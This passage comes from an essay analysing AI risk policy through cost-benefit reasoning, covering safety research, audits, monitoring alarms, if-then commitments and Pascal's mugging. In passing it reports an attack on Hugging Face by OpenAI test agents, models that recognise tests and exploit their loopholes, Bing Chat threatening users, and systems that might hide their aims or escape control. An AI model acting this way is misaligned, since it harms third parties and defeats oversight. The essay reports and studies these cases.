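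Gan takes most of his key inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It supposes that going from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly all mental work would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, whether both promises are possible then depends on a short calculation:

1. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
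2. If all the laboratory's computing power went to safety research, and that research were as productive as Gan's best fit to the group's judgements, each halving would take 2.9 months. The laboratory would need at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay.
4. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, no rule can keep both promises.

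This is only a minimum, since a laboratory that spent all 30 months on safety would never develop the final system. Gan also finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the original development schedule a year late. Its computing power will have grown by then, so it can keep to that schedule with a smaller share of its computing power and put the rest into safety. At 69% of the fitted productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

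If the regulator insists on the ceiling and the research is half as productive as the fitted value, development runs 25 months late. If the research is a quarter as productive, development runs 52 months late. A fixed ceiling on danger can therefore cause a short delay or a very long one, and the regulator has to adopt it before knowing which.

The fitted value is a guess that Gan bases on the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and on his own assumption about how such rules would work. Changing the 75% to 25%, 10% or 5%, and adjusting the ceiling to match, does not change the 57% or the 69%. The regulator could learn whether both promises are possible from evidence about the research, but not from better evidence about the overall risk.

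Not knowing whether a policy works doesn't always make it hard to choose one. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares fixed ways of dividing computing power under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where that research doesn't also speed up AI development, a rule chosen in advance leaves the risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best rule of the same kind chosen with full knowledge. The same rules do well whether the research is strong or weak, but they aren't necessarily safe. If the danger continues after the final system arrives, one of the chosen rules still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

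### From an incident report to a lower risk

The cheap policies in state laws are much weaker than Gan's, and most of them reduce the risk only through a series of steps. Incident reporting, for example, can prevent a catastrophe only if a smaller incident with the same cause happens first. Somebody has to notice that incident and report it, and the office that receives the report has to work out what went wrong. Developers then have to fix the fault, and the fix has to work on the later, more capable system that would have caused the catastrophe.

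Suppose the five steps have chances of success of 50%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones succeed. Multiplying them gives an efficacy of 1%. If every step is only half as likely to succeed, the efficacy falls to about 0.03%. That is still high enough to justify spending $1 billion if the risk is 1%, but far too low if the risk is 0.1%. If any step always fails, the efficacy is zero.

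Hospitals have long used incident-reporting systems. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies of them in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* They found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures after reports, which is the fourth step in the example, but little evidence that patients did better as a result.

People who want AI incident reporting often point to aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses. Flying has become much safer since then, but engines, radar and training have also improved, and there is no comparable country without a reporting system to measure against. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from the reports.

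The number of incident reports is a poor measure of success. If AI developers report twice as many incidents next year, their systems may have become more dangerous, or their staff may have become better at noticing problems. To show that it was reducing the risk, an office would have to count the faults that developers fixed because of its warnings and check whether the same faults returned.

### Disclosure, audits and outside tests

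There is better evidence that disclosure can change what companies do. From 2010, an American law required mine owners that file reports with the financial regulator to include their safety records in those reports. The records were already public, so the law only made them more visible to investors. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to report. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%.

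A mine's injury record lists past injuries, which investors can compare with the previous year's, while an AI developer's safety framework mostly describes what the company intends to do. If investors and journalists can check little of a framework, publishing it will probably put less pressure on the developer than the mining law put on mining companies.

Audits can fail because of who pays for them. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with nearly 500 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met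 the pollution standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varied between plants).

Under the old arrangement, auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. An AI audit law could fail in the same way, imposing the full cost of audits with little of the benefit, if developers pick auditors who want to be hired again next year.

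California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which created something close to a randomised trial of government inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected employers, with a plausible range from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspections led to job losses.

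Outside testing has also changed AI products. In 2018 researchers published tests showing that face analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the tests after the companies released new versions. Error rates for that group had dropped by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the 2018 tests, had error rates of 31% and 23%. With only five companies and no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, this is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the differences are large.

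All these studies concern harms that happen often enough to count. An inspector can see a missing guard on a machine, and anybody with enough photographs can measure an error rate. But an evaluator doesn't know exactly which signs would show that an AI system might one day escape control, and the system might behave differently during a test.

An official therefore has to discount the figures heavily before using them for catastrophic risk. Suppose she gives only a 1 in 100 chance that disclosure works as well against an AI catastrophe as it did against mining injuries, and otherwise expects it to do nothing. The average efficacy is 0.13%. That is about nine times what a $1 billion policy needs if the risk is 1%, and slightly too little if the risk is 0.1%. Her 1 in 100 is still a judgement, but it is a more specific one than a bare guess at the efficacy, and others can ask her which differences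 between mines and AI laboratories led her to it. (She should also be wary of choosing whichever policy has the highest estimate, since that estimate is more likely than the others to be inflated.)

### What the Hugging Face investigation changed

Outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents counted roughly 700 agents. Other developers can learn from this count that a large number of agents may join in an attack, which they could not learn from a statement that a test had gone wrong.

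But the finding alone did not make the next test safer. Suppose ten developers run tests with the same weakness and each is equally likely to cause a disaster. If the investigation leads one of them to fix it, nine-tenths of the danger from that weakness remains. Even if all ten fix it, the danger may return when a more capable system finds another way out. Fixes that the developers would have made anyway also don't count as benefits of the investigation.

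Disclosure laws need the same scrutiny. If Fist and colleagues are right that neither the Californian nor the New York law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident, a cost-benefit analysis shouldn't credit those laws with the benefits of the investigation. A better-drafted law would add the most when the victim doesn't notice the attack and the developer would rather not disclose it.

### Policies that might make things worse

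The studies of mines and workplaces found improvements, but a policy can also increase the risk. A company that must report every dangerous ability it finds has a reason to look less hard. A detailed public account of an incident could teach criminals how to repeat it. Safety research could help developers build more capable systems sooner.

Suppose a $1 billion policy has a 10% chance of removing 1% of the risk and otherwise does nothing. Its average efficacy is 0.1%, and if the risk is 1%, the policy is worth about $6.5 billion. If it also has a 10% chance of increasing the risk by 1%, its average efficacy falls to zero and the $1 billion buys no expected benefit. The policy is worth its cost only if the chance of that much harm is below about 8.5%. A 2% chance of increasing the risk by 5% would also cancel the whole expected benefit.

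If a policy's average efficacy is zero, its benefit is zero whether the catastrophic risk is 1 in a million or 50%, and if the average is negative, a larger risk makes the policy worse. People who are very worried about AI therefore have the most reason to ask whether a proposal could backfire.

Gan shows how this could happen with policies that sound safe. One rule in his model reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, which slows development. If the safety research produces nothing useful, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. Making laboratories do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

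Whether a pause helps can also depend on its timing. Even if safety research is useless, a one-year pause at the start of Gan's scenario lowers the risk by 4.7 points. The early systems are not very dangerous, and because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the laboratory later passes through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on Gan's assumption that moving through a stage twice as fast doesn't more than double the monthly danger of developing new systems. If it does, catching up after an early pause could be dangerous too.

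The possibility of harm is not enough reason to reject these policies. Across ten versions of the scenario in which safety research works, reserving computing power lowers the risk by 15 to 71 points. Even if the reduction is only 15 points, the rule lowers the risk on average unless the chance that the research is useless is about 75% or higher. The case for the rule on older models is much weaker, because its effect across the same ten versions ranges from a 36-point fall in risk to a 12-point rise.

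Assigning a 10% chance to a policy helping and 10% to it harming is a claim about that policy, and it needs a reason like any other estimate. A critic therefore can't assume that the two possibilities cancel out whenever nobody knows whether a policy helps or harms. The evidence suggests that workplace inspections help. A rule that forces a company to publish exactly how its system broke into a power grid could obviously help attackers, and the government could instead have the company send the details to officials in private.

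Careful design can remove some of the ways a policy might backfire. American aviation authorities generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot promptly reports it to NASA's system, which gives pilots a reason to come forward. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for faults that a developer finds and reports itself. A rule could also take computing power for safety research only from customers, without changing the pace of development. In Gan's model, if that research turned out to be useless, customers would lose some services but the risk would stay the same.

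## Is it better to act now or to wait for evidence?

A government that is unsure of both the size of the risk and the effect of a policy faces what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm in the meantime.

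*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes a starker version from the previous year's edition, in which early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk later.

The dilemma is especially hard for loss of control, because experts disagree so much about how likely it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), preventing it would take a lot of advance work on technical problems and on governments' ability to test systems. If AI improves very fast and systems hide their real aims, that work may have to start before the danger is clear, even though it costs money and the danger may never arise.

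One compromise is to act now on some risks and wait for evidence on others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting to observe severe harms before reducing them, but supports deferring work on some risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities that would cause them. Deferring is safe only if people see those risks coming in time. The paper predicts that they will if safety research speeds up along with AI, but that prediction is also uncertain.

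### How much evidence is enough?

In 2024, Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, the stricter California bill that preceded SB 53.

One reason for a high standard of evidence is that AI may add little to an existing danger. Bommasani and Singer's group therefore recommends looking at marginal risk, the risk beyond what people already accept from older technologies such as search engines. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what a search engine would, restricting the chatbot prevents almost no harm. A cost-benefit analysis should also use marginal risk, since an AI policy can't remove a risk that would exist without AI.

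*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that requiring strong evidence before acting can stop governments from gathering that evidence. The existing evidence is incomplete in predictable ways. Companies choose what to disclose, and when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. Some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented ones leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

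Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades arguing that more research was needed before anyone acted. They report that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI or technology companies that the 2024 article did not disclose. The article now states that several authors have unlisted affiliations. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

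In their main reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules would reduce the ignorance. They list 15 process measures, including most of the low-cost policies discussed here.

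Without a legal duty to document dangers, companies have a reason not to put them in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help an opposing lawyer in court. If the law requires a written risk assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by not writing one.

They go too far when they call the downside of registration "practically negligible" compared with the long list of risks from AI. They should compare it with only the part of those risks that registration would remove, which may also be negligible. Some of their 15 measures could also have large effects beyond paperwork. These measures would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, and companies might then have to match whatever the most cautious competitor does, which may be desirable.

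The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani was a lead writer of the 2025 California report, which recommends transparency rules, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, partly because they generate evidence. Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that only observed harm counts. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. As with asteroids, that prediction rests on a tested theory, which AI researchers lack. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts AI itself.

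### When a decision cannot be undone

Waiting can be worthwhile even if acting now would pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose a developer wants to publish an open model, which nobody can recall once it is out. Over ten years, the model will bring $2 billion a year in benefits if it is safe, or do $10 billion a year in net damage if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is 10%. Without discounting, publishing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion, or $8 billion.

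Now suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. If the developer waits, it never publishes a dangerous model, and a safe one still brings nine years of benefits. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × $18 billion, or $16.2 billion. That is $8.2 billion more than publishing now, even though waiting gives up a year of benefits. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a later choice open.

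Waiting is not worthwhile if the developer would learn nothing during the year. It would then publish anyway, a year late, and the expected value would fall to $7.2 billion. Waiting is also not worthwhile if a year of use would reveal the danger as reliably as a year of testing and the developer could then recall every copy. In that case, publishing at once would be worth $17 billion, because the dangerous model would do only one year of damage.

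Option value can be a reason to delay regulation as well. If a halt to AI development delays a medicine by a year, lifting the halt cannot help the patients who died waiting. A law may also stay in force long after the evidence for it has collapsed, though a government can limit this problem by setting an expiry date. A cheap reporting rule is easier to undo than a halt or the release of an open model, since the only loss after repeal is the money already spent.

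### How models of learning reach opposite conclusions

Economists have studied how fast a society should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. Their answers depend on how they assume people learn whether it is dangerous.

In the model that Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) describe in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and some of the industries using it would then be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming:

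yearly change in μ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Here μ is the probability that a disaster will happen, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is going to happen. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, so twenty years without a disaster lower μ to about 8%.

If half the industries using the technology could not switch back, the best policy would take about 40 years to reach full adoption for a technology that raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years for one that raises it by 1.8 points. A better technology should spread more slowly because it could do more damage. The version published as Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limits this result to damage that is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Private companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

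In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They grow just as confident after twenty years of no use as after twenty years of universal use. Delay therefore gives up some output but no knowledge, which makes it look very attractive. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and leave that for later work.

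Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people can learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology also does damage of 5, and second-period results count for 0.9 as much as first-period results. The table shows the share of the economy that should adopt the technology in the first period, calculated from Gans's equations.

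| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nobody can learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If people can't learn whether the technology is harmful, adopting it is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 20%. If they can learn by using it and can reverse their decision, the limit rises to 32%, because they stop after one period if the result is bad. (The limit is 1.9 ÷ 5.9. Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff equation gives a plus.) When adoption is irreversible, the ability to learn makes an optimist more careful and leads a moderate pessimist to try the technology in part of the economy.

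Gans mainly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which are harms that a society survives and can count. Learning by use, like incident reporting, can help prevent an event that kills billions only if smaller accidents come first.

### A speed limit that moves

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company can raise the level of a technology over time but never lower it. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because others bear much of the harm if things go wrong.

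Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps the technology's level at each date and adjusts the cap as she learns. She sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself. If the company goes up to the cap, she gets the outcome she would have chosen. The company stays below it only when it decides that going slower is in its own interest, usually to keep open the option of stopping. Society is less willing to take risks than the company, so it benefits from that restraint too.

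Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee across everything the company might know and every degree of risk-seeking the model allows. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), has a similar result for a quota that changes as the regulator learns.

This guarantee protects the regulator only against ignorance about the company. She still needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful to decide where to set the ceiling. Two regulators who start from 1 in a million and 5% could set very different ceilings, and the theorem would hold for both. The model also assumes that she can measure the technology's level and enforce the ceiling. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of limits and how to monitor them to democratic debate.

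In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in early June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face. Even without that attack, three years without a disaster would be weak evidence against the letter, just as a highway barrier that has saved nobody in three years may still have been worth installing.

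### What is a warning worth?

A government can pay to look for a danger rather than rely on time or widespread use to reveal it. Gans suggests improving what he calls lab learning, or finding harms before a product reaches the market, and a government testing team does roughly that.

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. If nothing the government could learn would change its decision, the information has no value for that decision.

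Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new class of AI systems will do $1 trillion of damage, and that a $100 billion response, such as withdrawing them for a time, would avert it. (These figures are invented.) Responding now would cost $100 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, so the government should not respond now. The response is worth its cost only if the chance of that damage is above 10%.

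A monitoring programme costs $50 million. It raises the alarm 30% of the time when the danger is real and 2% of the time when it is not. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The chance of a true alarm is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%.
2. The chance of a false alarm is 99% × 2%, or 1.98%.
3. The chance of any alarm is therefore 2.28%, and about 13% of alarms are true. That is above 10%, so the government should respond to an alarm.
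4. Responding to alarms averts an expected $3 billion of damage (0.3% of $1 trillion) and has an expected cost of $2.28 billion (2.28% of $100 billion).
5. After subtracting the $50 million for monitoring, the programme gains about $0.67 billion.

The programme is a good investment, though only narrowly, even though it misses most real dangers and most of its alarms are false. If the false alarm rate is 3% instead of 2%, only about 9% of alarms are true, which is too few to justify responding to one. A sensible agency would then ignore the alarms, and the $50 million spent on the programme would be wasted. An agency that responded anyway would lose about $320 million.

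The agency could do better by investigating each alarm before responding. Suppose each investigation costs $1 billion, confirms every true alarm and rules out 90% of false ones. Even with a 3% false alarm rate, the programme would then gain about $2.3 billion. Much of the value of a government testing office may come from investigating alarms before paying for a very expensive response.

The alarm also has to come in time. Suppose the false alarm rate is the original 2%, but half of the true alarms come too late for the response to work. Responding would then cost $2.28 billion and avert only $1.5 billion of expected damage, so the government would be right to ignore the alarms.

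Deciding whether to monitor still requires an estimate of the risk. With a 2% false alarm rate, this programme can change the government's decision only if the chance of danger is between about 0.7% and 13%. Below that range, the danger is too improbable to justify $100 billion even after an alarm. Above it, the government should respond whether or not there is an alarm. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 0.1% should reject the programme unless its false alarm rate can be reduced to about 0.2%. Gathering evidence is therefore not automatically a neutral compromise between people who disagree about the risk.

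Evidence about how well a response works can be valuable too. In Gan's model, if the regulator keeps both the ceiling on danger and the deadline, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services when she has to allow for the possibility that safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's best guess. They would lose 4.1% if she knew that the best guess was right.

### Promises that depend on a warning sign

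An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it. In the example with 2% false alarms, monitoring repays its cost if the government is at least 7% likely to act on an alarm. If the government is certain to act, it gets the full $0.67 billion.

In a conditional commitment, often called an "if-then" commitment, a company or government names a warning sign and states in advance what it will do if the sign appears, such as adding safeguards, delaying a release or stopping training. People who disagree about the risk can agree to this more easily than to a halt, because sceptics expect that the sign will never appear and the promise will cost little, while those who are worried know a response will be ready if it is needed. In the monitoring example, promising to respond to an alarm has an expected cost of $2.28 billion, compared with $100 billion for responding now.

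For this to work, the warning sign has to be specific enough that people can't argue about whether it has appeared, and tests have to be able to detect it. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. It also helps if outsiders judge the results, because a company that has to pay for the response has a reason not to find the sign in its own product.

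The people who made the promise must also still want to keep it when the time comes, or someone must be able to make them. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if a regulator never gains by replacing it later. In the version of their model with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee. A company's promise to stop training lacks this protection, because stopping when the warning sign appears may give the lead to a rival that made no such promise.

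Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most were voluntary. Companies kept some of the less costly promises. When testing could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, several developers released the models with added safeguards. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

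Promises to stop have proved harder to keep. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI reached one of its own thresholds in September, when it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios) reported that the company restricted the full capabilities to a small group of testers. This was a real response to a warning sign, but it still allowed OpenAI to sell a limited version of the model.

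A law can make such promises harder to break. California already requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but doesn't specify how strict the commitments must be. Legislators could write the warning sign and the response into the law and apply them to every large developer. A company that stopped would then know that its domestic rivals had to stop at the same point, although foreign developers outside the law's reach could continue.

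## Can a tiny probability justify a policy?

In a cost-benefit analysis, a large enough harm can outweigh any cost, however unlikely the harm is. Critics of AI policy object that this reasoning would justify action against every imaginable disaster that is big enough, so a government that prepares for an AI catastrophe should also prepare for an alien invasion.

### The wager and the mugger

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on the existence of God: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." In this argument, heaven is infinitely good, so even a tiny chance of reaching it has infinite expected value and outweighs any earthly loss.

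The problem also arises when the payoffs are finite. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun but asks Pascal for his wallet anyway, promising to bring back 2,000 times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, because the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to have the money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected net gain is 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

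Pascal's first reply was good, and his mistake was to abandon it. If he had kept lowering the probability as fast as the promise grew, no promise would have been large enough to persuade him. But it is hard to say why the probability should fall that fast. Yudkowsky (2007), who named the problem in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, points out that a few symbols can describe an enormous number. In one notation, a 3, two arrows and another 3 stand for about 7.6 trillion, and a third arrow makes the number unimaginably larger. Someone who considers simpler claims more probable will hardly lower the probability for the extra arrow.

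Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger asks him to buy a pint of a certain ale, because its brewery is also developing a vaccine and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. This version is closer to a request for public money because each part of the story is physically possible.

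### Is AI policy a mugging?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the case for AI policy to Pascal's wager in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that some people consider extinction unfathomably bad because it would prevent every future human life, including simulated ones. On that view, preventing extinction should be everyone's top priority all the time. They also object to a more modest calculation that counts only billions of deaths, because even a 1% risk would then support drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

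The second calculation has little to do with Pascal's problem, which arises only when the probability is so small that the case for acting depends entirely on the size of the stakes. A 1% chance is not tiny, and people insure their homes against less likely fires. If the 1% is wrong, the fault lies in the evidence for it.

Some probabilities really are known to be that small. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide, and Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, cites an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that one of the rest will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Finding the rest would cost up to $1.2 billion, and she assumes that this would remove 5% of the risk. Even if every such impact killed everyone, the search would lower the chance of extinction by only 1 in 3 billion. At $7 million per life, that is worth about $770,000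 to Americans and $19 million to everyone now alive, so the search fails a cost-benefit test by a wide margin. (It would also find smaller asteroids, which this sum leaves out.)

The AI risk is different because nobody knows that it is tiny. Even if an official thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the more worried experts are right about a 1% risk, her average estimate of the risk is still at least 1 in 10,000. To bring it below 1 in a million, she would have to be more than 99.99% sure that those experts are wrong, and ignorance alone cannot justify that much confidence.

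Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the 1 in 100 figure is as arbitrary as the estimates, and that people who fear an alien invasion could ask for the same treatment. To answer them, a government needs a reason to give one group's fears more weight than another's.

### Whose deaths count?

In Pascal's mugging, a limit on the possible loss stops the mugger from raising the stakes forever. Phillips-Robins describes a result by the economist Martin Weitzman in which, under certain assumptions about extreme outcomes, the expected loss from climate change is infinite and society should spend almost all its income on preventing climate change. Phillips-Robins replies that human extinction is the worst possible loss and cannot be infinitely bad, since people accept small risks of death in exchange for other things. But he adds that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the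 limit.

The table shows the most that a government should pay to remove an extinction threat that has Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, at $7 million per life and without discounting. The two larger populations come from Kosonen, who assumes that 11 billion people are alive at any time and that each lives for 80 years.

| Whose lives count | Number of people | Most the government should pay |
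|---|---|---|
| Americans alive now | 330 million | $0.23 |
| Everyone alive now | 8 billion | $5.60 |
| Everyone, if humanity lasts another million years | 140 trillion | $98,000 |
| Everyone, if humanity lasts another billion years | 140,000 trillion | $98 million |

A government that counts only its living citizens can safely ignore Pascal's mugger, because the loss it considers has an upper limit. For the United States, that limit is about $2,300 trillion, the value of all American lives. When the probability falls below the break-even floor set by this limit, no claim about the size of the harm can justify a policy. Anyone who counts all future generations loses most of this protection.

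### Accepting expected value at every probability

Some philosophers would follow expected value however small the probability. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson defines "fanaticism" as the view that a large enough prize makes a gamble better than a modest certain good, at any probability above zero. In his example, a fanatic would spend $2,000 on research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives rather than on saving one person from malaria for certain.

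Wilkinson knows that most people find this absurd, but he thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

He also gives an argument that doesn't assume expected value theory:

1. Start with saving one life for certain.
2. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better.
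3. Reduce the probability by another millionth of itself and raise the number of lives enormously. That seems better again.
4. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anybody is below 1 in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that at some step no number of extra lives could make up for losing a millionth of the remaining probability. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call views that rule out such trades "timid" and views that allow them "reckless", and they define both for bad outcomes as well as good ones. Wilkinson concedes that some readers will prefer timidity, but he argues further that it has stranger consequences. For instance, if extra lives add less value the more good lives there have been, an official's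 choice today would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

Wilkinson's argument only works if the number of lives at stake can grow without limit, and its second step already involves more lives than there are people alive today. An official who gives full weight to every living person, and none to anyone else, can therefore apply expected value at every probability without becoming a fanatic. But leaving out future people is a substantial moral choice, and anyone who counts them still has to answer Wilkinson's argument.

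### Rounding down to zero

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, takes the opposite view. He would treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, because people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes ruin themselves with almost no chance of gaining anything. The usual argument for expected value is that results average out over many decisions. As Wilkinson recounts, Monton replies that we live only once and will die before the unlikely gains arrive. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, so the results can average out across all of them. That answer is less convincing for extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from the average.

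People who ignore small probabilities have to say how small. Kosonen reports three answers:

- The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which sensible people ignored.
- The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between the daily risks of death at ages 47 and 37, and he thought it kept nobody awake.
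- Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing fifty tails in a row. He thinks reasonable people can choose different thresholds.

All three thresholds let Pascal refuse the mugger, but they have different implications for AI policy. Kosonen assumes that $1 billion of AI safety spending would remove 1% of a 0.1% risk, a reduction of 1 in 100,000. A $10,000 donation would then lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion. These figures are judgements, but they show how the thresholds work.

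| Threshold | The whole $1 billion | One $10,000 donation |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Count | Ignore |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count | Count |

Under Condorcet's threshold, a government should consider the programme, but if 100,000 donors could fund it together, each should treat their own donation as useless.

### One policy or many?

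In an example from Kosonen, an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and a great many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If each operator rounds that chance down to zero and does nothing, the asteroid hits, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, which few people consider a Pascalian mistake even though one vote hardly ever decides an election.

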